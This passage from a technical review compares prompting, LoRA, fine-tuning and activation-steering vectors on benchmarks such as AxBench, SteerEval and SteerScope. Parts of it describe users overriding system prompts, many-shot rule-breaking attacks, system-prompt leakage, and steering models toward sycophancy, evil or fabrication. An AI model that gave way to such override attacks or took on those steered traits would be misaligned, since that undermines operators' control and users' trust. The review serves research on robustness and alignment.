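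Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for replacing weak steering at many positions with strong steering at one. The new strength is the original strength times the total attention on all the steered positions, divided by the attention on the one that remains. If the remaining position receives a tenth of the total, the strength must be ten times larger. Of the strengths tested on OLMo 3 7B, the one the rule predicted gave the smallest average mismatch with continuous steering. It isn't necessarily the best strength to use, since matching continuous steering closely may also reproduce the damage it does.

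There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for the additive edits, each ten times the one before, and continuous steering may have needed a strength in between. They also computed the vectors from activations at the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering applies them, so the vectors may suit that position better than later ones. In several settings, continuous steering, or steering whose strength varied over the answer, still gave more control.

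The experimental results don't follow from the theorem either, since the experiments use ordinary vectors that need not satisfy its conditions. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the effect may last because the edit alters some internal state that persists, or because it changes the first few words, which then shape what follows. In one of their examples, the steered model's first word is "Sorry", and a model that starts this way will probably go on to refuse. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

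### What a prompt cannot teach

Showing that a method can match a prompt means less if prompts themselves are limited. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies those limits through prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input at every layer. Any text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, and any soft prompt to some prefix, so a limit on prefixes applies to all three. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves layer by layer that any soft prompt corresponds to some prefix, provided both versions treat token positions in the same way.

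The limit comes from the attention formula above. With a prefix of one vector, a head's output becomes

new output = s × (value of the prefix) + (1 − s) × (old output)

where s is the share of attention that the prefix takes. In the earlier example the added token took 3/8, so the attention on every other token fell by 3/8 as well. If the head had paid one word twice as much attention as another, it still does. Within that layer, a prefix can draw attention away from the user's text and push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make the head look for something different. Changing the weights can.

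Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in very small models. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. But when they trained a model from the start on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two), a prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

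In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a similar model with four layers, a rank-1 LoRA with exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%, so the prefix's size doesn't explain its failure.

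These are toy models, and the theorem covers one layer at a time. A prefix in the first layer changes the second layer's input, so it can indirectly change the attention there. Petrov and colleagues argue that this is still less flexible than retraining, but they don't prove a general limit for deep models. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but in the April 2024 revision they changed this to "potentially less expressive". They later showed that a transformer with a prefix can approximate any function from one sequence to another if its pretrained weights are suitably chosen. That is an existence theorem too, and nobody trains models to have such weights.

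Researchers also disagree about how much the limit matters in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that a longer prefix moves the overall attention pattern further from the original, and attributes prefix-tuning's weak results to something other than an inability to change attention. Both findings can be true, because a longer prefix can take a larger share of attention without changing the relative attention among the user's tokens.

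Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also conclude, by a different argument, that only weight changes can overcome some of the limits on prompting. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, they treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks it faces. This evidence can make one known task much more probable than the others, but it can't raise the probability of a task that started at zero.

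This may not be a serious restriction for many alignment tasks. A model trained on a large part of the internet was trained on examples of politeness, refusals and admissions of ignorance, and a prompt only has to elicit them. The railway example is less clear. The model can certainly write "I'm not sure", but it also has to identify which questions it can't answer, and if it lacks that skill, the theory gives no reason to expect an instruction to supply it.

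If prompts can't teach new skills, a prompt that makes a model misbehave must draw on skills the model already has. Petrov and colleagues infer from the success of such attacks that current alignment methods mask unwanted skills rather than remove them.

### A LoRA correction as an adjustable vector

The connection between weight changes and activation edits is easiest to see at rank 1. The matrix B then has a single column b, and A has a single row a. For an input x,

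(W + ba)x = Wx + (a·x)b

The correction adds the same vector b each time, multiplied by a·x, a number that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. In the railway example, training could find a vector a that makes this weight large for obscure questions and nearly zero for the French Revolution, whereas a fixed steering vector's strength can't vary with the input. At rank 8, the correction adds eight vectors, each with its own input-dependent weight.

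Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the comparison to a whole feedforward network. The kind they analyse, which Llama also uses, has three weight matrices. Two expand the activation, and the third brings the product of their outputs back to the original size. They compare a small change in the activation entering the network with small changes in the three matrices, using a first-order approximation that ignores products of small changes.

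Changes to the first two matrices give expressions of the same form as an edit made before the feedforward network. Such an edit can't imitate a change to the third matrix, but an edit made after the network can. They consider an edit at the end of the whole layer better still, because it can also imitate changes in attention. In the model they measured, the feedforward output was only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output.

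For any single input, an activation edit can exactly reproduce fine-tuning by adding the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. But this difference varies from one input to the next, and computing it requires the fine-tuned model, so the practical question is whether a simple rule can approximate it for all inputs. Adila and colleagues assume that the changes are small and that the required edit is close to a linear function of the activation. They warn that this relationship may not hold when the changes are large.

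They also prove, in a simplified layer, that each method can do things the other can't. The layer outputs x + F(x), its input plus the feedforward network's contribution. Fine-tuning the last matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while a linear edit at the end of the layer can only transform their sum.

Their experiments use an edit that depends on the input. At every layer, it applies two thin trained matrices to the activation and adds the result, so it is closer to ReFT than to a fixed vector, both in form and in the setup work it needs. On six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and long inputs, its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. It has about 0.04% as many trained parameters as the model has weights, roughly a tenth as many as LoRA.

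On the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, LoRA scored an average of 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while the activation edit scored 0.9 points below it. These results contradict the abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms LoRA.

Adila and colleagues also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer, which is closer to the steering vectors in the cost comparison. It trailed full fine-tuning by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, which is still impressive for so few trained parameters. But the benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, so the results are weak evidence about tone, refusals or honesty.

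### Finding the vector

If a good fixed vector exists, one way to get it is to train a LoRA correction and convert it. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast each activation changes as they turn the correction up from zero, then use the average over many prompts as the steering vector. This introduces two kinds of error, because the correction's true effect curves away from a straight line as its strength grows and the best vector varies from prompt to prompt. They derive upper bounds for both.

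They tested the method on three small models, requesting three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) singly and in combination. The converted vectors produced a requested style 42.6% of the time, or 46.4% with an extra training step designed to reduce the errors. Ordinary difference-in-means vectors did so 27.4% of the time. The LoRA corrections reached 78.2% and 79.9%. The gap between the corrections and the converted vectors isn't a fair measure of what conversion loses, because the vectors acted at one layer and the corrections at all of them.

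Results also varied widely around the averages. With the extra step, the vectors produced bullet points 65.9% of the time but analogies only 19.8%, possibly because an analogy has to fit the question, which is hard to achieve with a fixed vector at a single layer. Conversion saves storage but no setup work, since someone has to train the LoRA correction first.

The alternative is to train the vectors directly. Sinii and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did this with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The language model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward for each attempt that contains the correct answer. They compared training all the weights, only a LoRA correction, and only steering vectors. Vakada and colleagues (2026), in *Label-free steering*, also kept the weights frozen. They trained one vector per layer and derived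 the reward from the model's own attempts instead of known answers.

According to Meral and colleagues, both teams matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning, and Venhoff and colleagues closed most of the gap to models trained this way by using a classifier to choose where to add each vector. A few fixed vectors can thus recover most of what such training achieves in mathematics. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view that steering vectors amplify computations the model can already perform, and these results fit that view. It doesn't follow that vectors could recover the gains from training that adds knowledge or a new skill.

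Finding the vectors also takes more compute than the low setup figure calculated for a difference in means, because the model still has to generate all those attempts and train on them.

Meral and colleagues measured how far a vector found with little compute falls short of one found by training, in image and video generators rather than language models. They took models that reinforcement learning had improved and added fixed vectors to the original versions. In one set of tests, they trained the vectors to imitate the improved model's output. In the other, they used the difference between the two models' mean activations.

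Across six image models, the trained vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement, while the averaged vectors recovered between 12.2% and 79.0%. The trained vectors were the same for every prompt, so the frozen model itself must have turned the same edit into a different improvement for each image. Training the vectors took up to 17 hours of GPU time per image model.

The averages failed in different ways. For a model trained to produce images that people prefer, the average pointed in nearly the right direction but was too small, and increasing the steering strength recovered much of the loss. For a model trained to render text in images, the average pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the component along the average from the trained vectors, the remainder still produced 96% of the vectors' gain.

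## Experiments on adding a chosen concept to a model's answers

Even when theory shows that a suitable vector exists, experiments are needed to test whether the usual procedures find it. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested prompts, fine-tuning and activation edits on the same task. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction and include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even if it is unrelated to the question.

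### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from existing sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder's features have no names, so language models had already written a short description of each one, such as "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of two layers in the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and each of two layers in the 9-billion-weight model.

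Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the 72 that include the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other 72 in its usual way, in reply to different instructions. Fine-tuning uses only the 72 that include the concept. For the prompting method, a language model writes an instruction for each concept, which goes before the user's text.

The test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday requests, and answers of up to 128 tokens. For activation edits, five of the instructions serve to choose the strength from 14 candidates, and the other five to score the result. The judge, a language model, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

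score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which used the same marking scheme, gives an example in which a user asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. With a "China" feature turned up, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so its score was 0.

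Under this rule an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method that averages 0.24 must therefore have scored zero on at least 76% of its answers.

### The scores

The table averages the two layers for each model. The last column is the average over all four sets of concepts.

| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
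| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts, because Wu and colleagues lacked the computing for more.

LoReFT is the strongest version of ReFT, the learned activation edit from the first section. It selects a few directions in activation space and changes the activation only along those:

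h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions, Rh is the activation's current position along them, and Wh + b is the learned target position for that activation. The edit applies to the tokens of the user's input at several layers.

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction, w. During training, it takes the dot product of w and each activation to score how strongly the concept is present. It then adds w to the activations, using the average of the highest scores as the strength. Training makes answers that contain the concept more likely, while a penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero. After training, w works like any other steering vector, with one strength for all tokens. The last method in the table adds the vector for one sparse autoencoder feature.

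Prompting scores highest overall, but only because of its lead on the 9B model. On the 2B model, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning score almost the same. Prompting's score is 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while the other methods' scores barely change. A likely reason is that larger models follow instructions better. The trained methods learn from the same 72 or 144 examples at both model sizes.

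Wu and colleagues' conclusion that activation edits are far behind prompting and fine-tuning depends on counting LoReFT as a fine-tuning method. They count it there, presumably because it needs similar training. But LoReFT doesn't change the weights, so it is an activation edit by the definition used here, and it scored higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The methods that clearly trail are those that add a single fixed vector, especially one that wasn't trained to produce the concept.

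### Recognising a concept and producing it

AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. Each method scores texts, and its result is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means came first with 0.942. A linear probe, which is a direction trained to separate the two kinds of text, scored 0.940, and a prompted language model scored 0.929.

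The same probe scored 0.098 when Wu and colleagues used it for steering. So a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it can be nearly useless for making a model write about that concept. The detection test may also be rather easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on it.

The training examples may explain part of the trouble with difference in means. GPT-4o mini wrote one group and Gemma the other, and the two groups answer different instructions. The vector therefore also contains accidental differences between the two models' writing and between the two sets of instructions.

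A higher steering strength can't make up for a poor direction. With every method, relevance fell steadily as the strength rose. In the earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell, probably because the text had started to become incoherent.

In an experiment reported in the appendix, Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for thousands of concepts on both Gemma models, then fitted a linear map (with a constant offset) from one model's vectors to the other's. On 500 concepts left out of the fitting, the converted vectors detected concepts about as well as before but steered less well. An operator with a large library of vectors might therefore be able to move it to a new base model without retraining every vector, though fitting the map still requires training many vectors on both models.

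### Training on preferences

AxBench also tested a single vector trained in the ordinary way to make the 72 concept answers more likely. It scored 0.026, the lowest of all the methods. This result depended heavily on the training recipe. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of vector with the same basic objective, but varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings. Their version averaged 0.65 on the same four sets.

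They then replaced the objective as well. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The software adds the vector at a random strength and computes

margin = β × (log-probability of the concept answer ÷ its length) − (log-probability of the plain answer ÷ its length)

Training widens this margin. The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the original model finds the concept answer much less likely than the plain one, so training pushes harder toward unusual behaviours. A second step removes the part of each activation that points along the vector, and training then favours the plain answer. The same vector can therefore be used to add the concept to answers or, by removing it from the activations, to suppress the concept.

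"Reference-free" means that the method, unlike DPO, does not measure how far each answer's probability has moved from the original model's. DPO uses this measure to keep the new model close to the old one. Wu and colleagues argue that this hinders steering, since the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. An earlier method that trained vectors on preferences with a reference scored only about 0.2 with a single vector.

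| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Single vector, ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The two larger models gave longer answers, up to 768 tokens, on a smaller set of 100 concepts. Their scores are therefore comparable with each other but not with those in the first two columns.

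LoRA and LoReFT now beat prompting on the 2B model, but prompting stays well ahead on all the larger models. Wu and colleagues write that RePS substantially narrows the gap, which is fair for the Gemma 2 models. But on the 27B model, changing the objective recovers only 0.04 of the 0.32 gap, and most of the progress since AxBench came from training ordinary vectors more carefully.

LoRA and LoReFT do worse than a single vector on the larger models, which is odd because both can make more varied changes. The authors suspect that a longer search for good settings would help. They also used LoRA at rank 4 on only four layers, a far smaller correction than the rank-8 one for every matrix in the cost calculation. Neither AxBench nor this follow-up is a good guide to how well LoRA can do with more layers and more data.

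### Suppressing a concept

An operator who wants a model to avoid a topic can say so in the system prompt or apply a steering vector with negative strength. Wu and colleagues compared the two on requests that invited the unwanted concept. They reversed the concept score, so that an answer without the concept gets 2. Prompting did better on every model, scoring 1.26 on the 27B model against 1.03 for a RePS vector.

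The order reversed when the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program can check. On the 12B model, a system prompt scored 0.43 and the RePS vector scored 0.87. On the 27B model, they scored 0.28 and 0.73. Repeating the instruction after the user's message lowered the prompt's score further.

The prompt did worse on the larger of these two models. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones. A system prompt and a hostile message both reach the model as text, so the answer depends on how closely the model follows each, whereas the vector acts on the activations whatever the message contains.

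In another test, the user's message contained a long series of examples that break the rule. The vector clearly outperformed a system prompt in the usual position before the message. It did about as well as a system prompt placed after the message, but the model sometimes revealed the system prompt to the user when it was placed there.

Wu and colleagues present RePS as a robust alternative to prompting, but their results are less conclusive than they look. The hostile messages targeted the system prompt, and none were designed to defeat the vector. The comparison also leaves out LoRA and full fine-tuning, which don't depend on an instruction in the prompt either. The vector holds up better than prompting under attack, but on ordinary requests it suppresses the concept less well or damages the answer more.

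### Copying a prompt token by token

If prompts work better than vectors, one could try to copy a prompt's effect on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this effect directly. They took an answer the model had written under a steering prompt and ran it through the model twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's effect at that token.

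When Llama 3.2 3B was prompted to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with the user), its activations changed strongly at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, but hardly changed at many other tokens. An ordinary steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

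h′ = h + α × λ(h) × z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering vector, and training also determines w and b, which set the strength for each token. This resembles a rank-1 LoRA correction, except that λ(h) can't go below zero, so the edit can turn off for some tokens. The main version, called Prompt Steering Replacement, adds such an edit at every layer and trains them all together to bring the activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces.

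On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, this version scored 0.871 on the 2B Gemma 2 model and 1.120 on the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. HyperSteer, a hypernetwork that produces edits from descriptions, also narrowly beat prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091. Both 9B results contradict AxBench's finding that no activation edit can match prompting on that model.

Most of the gain comes from changes other than the varying strength, which is the paper's main idea. On the 9B model, a fixed vector at one layer with ordinary training scored 0.633. Training it to match the prompt's activations raised the score to 0.903, adding a fixed vector at every layer raised it to 1.053, and letting the strength vary from token to token raised it to 1.120. On the 2B model, matching activations at a single layer lowered the score from 0.504 to 0.311, and only the versions that edit every layer did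 well.

On the 2B model, the new edit raised the average mark for the concept from 0.72 to 1.06 but lowered relevance from 1.76 to 1.43. On the 9B model, the concept mark rose from 1.06 to 1.20 and relevance fell from 1.86 to 1.74. The edit gets a higher total than the prompt because it adds the concept more strongly, but its answers are less relevant to the user's question. An operator might prefer the prompt's balance despite its lower total.

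The comparison also favours edits in two ways. Each edit has a strength chosen for its concept, while the prompt is a single unrevised draft. The edits are trained on answers from a stronger model, whereas Gemma writes its own when prompted.

In other tests, Heyman and Vandeputte tried to make models evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They adjusted the edits until the text was as coherent as under a prompt, then compared how strongly each trait appeared on a scale to 100. The new edit scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 on three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Vectors from a difference in means reached at most 34.8. The new edit was trained only on answers in which the prompt had worked, so it could avoid learning from the prompt's failures.

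Instructions about format were harder. On the 9B Gemma model, a prompt produced the right format 85.7% of the time and the best edit 71.9%. The best edit beat the prompt on two of four models. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for an answer in three sections, and an edit trained for "sections" in general cannot be given that number. Rules such as "refer refund requests over 200 euros to a manager" have the same problem.

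Combining an edit with a prompt worked better than either one alone. Adding a single-layer edit raised accuracy on the 9B model from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

The vectors still need little storage. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, two vectors in each of 32 layers take about 0.5 MB, compared with 42 MB for the LoRA correction. But setup takes much more work than it does for a difference in means, because someone has to write a prompt that works, collect answers and run backward passes through the whole model.

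### Better features from sparse autoencoders

In reply to the low score for sparse autoencoders, Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features were better than their descriptions. If a feature represents horses but is labeled "cavalry charges", steering with it will seem to fail.

The researchers replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, they recorded which features were active in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept only common tags and, for each forum, the 50 best matches. They also dropped features that had little effect on the model's output, though this filter made only a modest difference.

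Steering the 9B Gemma model with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench for several forums. It still fell short of prompting. The paper's title includes the claim that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but its text more carefully calls the work a partial rebuttal.

The comparison with LoRA is weak because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their new concepts. They compared their results with the old LoRA score, which was measured on AxBench's concepts and at different layers. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts are easier and that LoRA might have improved as well. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept.

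Better labels are only part of the explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the old descriptions and changed only which features they used, the selected features steered better than random ones. The low AxBench score was partly due to which features the test included.

The procedure finds features that work and then names them, but an operator with an alignment task starts with a behaviour and needs a feature for it. Such a feature may not exist. The method also gave poor results on Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful for research.

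### Broad and specific behaviours

AxBench treats all concepts alike, but some are much more specific than others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that sorts behaviours into three levels of specificity. The first level sets a broad aim, such as expressing independence. The second adds a manner, such as showing independence by describing one's own choices. The third requires exact wording, such as the term "self-authored". The benchmark has 72 behaviours, divided equally among personality, sentiment and language features.

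Each behaviour has 70 training questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The two answers differ in as few words as possible, which removes most of the accidental differences that AxBench's examples contain. Xu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a language model marked the answers much as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaging their results over the three models and the three kinds of behaviour gives:

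| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, instruction only | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Single vector, RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompting works about equally well at every level. On broad aims, both kinds of vector match a plain instruction and do slightly worse than a prompt with examples. Xu and colleagues write that activation edits fall substantially behind from the second level on, but in these averages the drop is small at the second level and large at the third, where a difference-in-means vector does hardly better than no steering.

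A fixed vector may be badly suited to making a model use exact words, because the model has to produce them once, at a suitable point, and write normally everywhere else. A constant push towards "self-authored" is either too weak at that point or too strong elsewhere. An edit whose strength varies by token might do better, but Xu and colleagues tested only fixed vectors. They didn't test fine-tuning either, so SteerEval can't show whether changing the weights would have the same weakness.

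These results help explain AxBench's ranking. Labels for sparse autoencoder features tend to describe particular words and phrases and to miss abstract ideas, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged. AxBench therefore leans towards specific concepts, where vectors do worst. Many alignment tasks, such as politeness or caution, involve broader concepts, and for these the choice between a prompt and a vector could depend on cost or on resistance to hostile users.

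AxBench and SteerEval differ in more than specificity. A difference in means scored 0.24 out of 2 on AxBench and about 2.8 out of 4 on the broad behaviours in SteerEval. SteerEval's closely matched answers probably helped, and so did its questions, which suit the behaviour enough that even unsteered models show some of it. In AxBench the model has to bring a concept such as apple trees into an answer about something else. Closely matched answers are not enough on their own, though, because SteerEval's were just as closely matched at the third level, where the method failed.

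### From concepts to alignment tasks

All of these rankings depend on automatic judges, and Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes in the judging. The judge gave a 0 for the concept when a feature for Spain led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, and again when a feature for cavalry produced a sentence about a horse. In a small trial, students tended to give higher marks than GPT-4o mini did, without clearly favouring one method over another, though the trial was too small to rule out such a bias. Gaps as large as the one between 0.24 and 0.89 would probably remain under a better judge, but the lead of 1.120 over 1.075 might not.

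The models in these comparisons are also small. The largest has 27 billion weights, less than a sixth as many as GPT-3. Prompting improved more than the activation edits did from 2B to 9B and from 12B to 27B, which suggests that it would keep its lead on ordinary requests in larger models. It might also remain weak against hostile messages. Two sizes in each of two model families are too few to establish either trend.

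AxBench's answers are limited to 128 tokens, or about 100 English words, and each follows a single request. The test therefore cannot show whether adding a vector at every token gradually degrades a longer text, or whether a prompt's influence fades over a long conversation.

The biggest doubt about the task is that AxBench has no questions on which the concept ought to stay out of the answer. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asked how to say "good evening" in French. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2, although no operator would want it. In an alignment task, the right behavior usually depends on the situation. In the railway example, the model should admit uncertainty about the obscure station and answer firmly about the French Revolution. An edit that made the model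 express doubt about everything could still earn full marks for the concept on AxBench.

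## Experiments on side effects and reliability

AxBench lowers an answer's score when it is irrelevant or badly written, but steering can also do damage that doesn't show in the answers AxBench scores. For example, a model steered to admit uncertainty may also become more willing to help with a burglary. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods for this kind of damage, including two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning, using a suite of 15 measures called SteerScope.

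The experiments used the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts drawn from sparse autoencoder labels, as in AxBench. For each concept, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and respond to the same instruction, which removes two of the accidental differences that may have spoiled AxBench's difference-in-means vectors.

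### Effect against damage

Comparing edits at one steering strength can mislead, because an edit may look harmless only because it is weak, or effective only because it is strong. Yang and colleagues ran most edits at 14 strengths and plotted a curve for each, with the concept score (0 to 2) on one axis and the damage on the other. Prompts and fine-tuned models have no strength to vary, so each appears as a single point.

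The damage figure combines eleven measures. A language model marks fluency and relevance to the instruction. Four tests cover ability: exam questions, language understanding, easy maths problems and instructions with rules that a program can check. One covers common misconceptions and two cover social bias. The last two are the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses. For each measure,

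damage = (unsteered score − steered score) ÷ range of the measure

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven results, so a composite of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

On either model, no activation edit produced more of the concept than the prompt without also causing more composite damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's edit at every layer, which copies a prompt's effect token by token, came closest. At its best overall setting, it raised the concept mark by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12.

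Some edits have a stronger effect than the prompt but also do more harm, so this result doesn't mean that the prompt beats every edit. An operator who needs the stronger effect could reasonably accept the extra harm. But most edits did more damage as their effect grew, and those that need no training, including a difference in means, generally had a worse trade-off between effect and damage than trained ones. Yang and colleagues did not test edits that act only at the start of an answer, such as Prefix Steering, which might do less harm.

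On the 2B model, weak steering with certain methods raised the exam score, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when the team reversed the vector's direction. If any small disturbance could raise the score, the direction wouldn't matter, so the concept itself seems to affect how well the model answers exam questions.

### How the weights could matter

The composite score weights all eleven measures equally, though few operators would consider them equally important. An edit that raised the share of harmful requests a model answers by 55 percentage points and changed nothing else would have a composite damage of 0.05. An edit that lost 10 points on every measure would score 0.10, but most companies would rather deploy the second edit.

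Improvements also cancel losses in the composite. If an edit raises the share of harmful requests the model answers by 20 points and lowers the share of harmless requests it refuses by 20 points, the composite would show no damage, even though the edit has weakened the model's safety training.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the prompt's position depends on the weights given to the measures by drawing a million random sets of weights. In each draw, they looked for another method and setting with both a higher concept mark and less damage than the prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, they found none in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, those shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has perhaps a one in ten chance of finding something better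 than the prompt, and should look at the separate measures.

The test varies the weights but not the choice of measures. It also uses AxBench's concepts, which tend to be specific words and topics. Vectors did almost as well as prompts on SteerEval's broad behaviours, but nobody has drawn SteerScope's curves for those behaviours.

### New languages

An operator may prepare a behaviour with English examples and then serve users in many languages. Yang and colleagues tested how well the behaviour carries over by giving the models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In each language, they measured the gain over the unsteered model on AxBench's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. The share of the gain retained outside English is the average gain in the other four languages divided by the gain in English.

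| Method | 2B: gain in English | 2B: gain in other languages | 2B: share retained | 9B: gain in English | 9B: gain in other languages | 9B: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Prompt-copying edit, every layer | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
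| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The figures for full fine-tuning come from only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model, while the other figures come from 50.

On the 2B model, a difference in means loses more than half of its gain outside English because the answers become less relevant and less fluent. It raises the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grows from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Most of the other methods in the 2B comparison show the same pattern. One possible reason is that a small model writes less reliably in Korean than in English and is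 therefore more easily disrupted.

The gap in the share retained nearly disappears on the larger model, where a difference in means reaches 0.88 and the prompt 0.95. But the share doesn't measure the size of the gain, and the prompt's gain in the other languages is still three times as large. The highest share on the 9B model, 1.23, came from a linear probe whose gain in English was only 0.21.

### How much data each method needs

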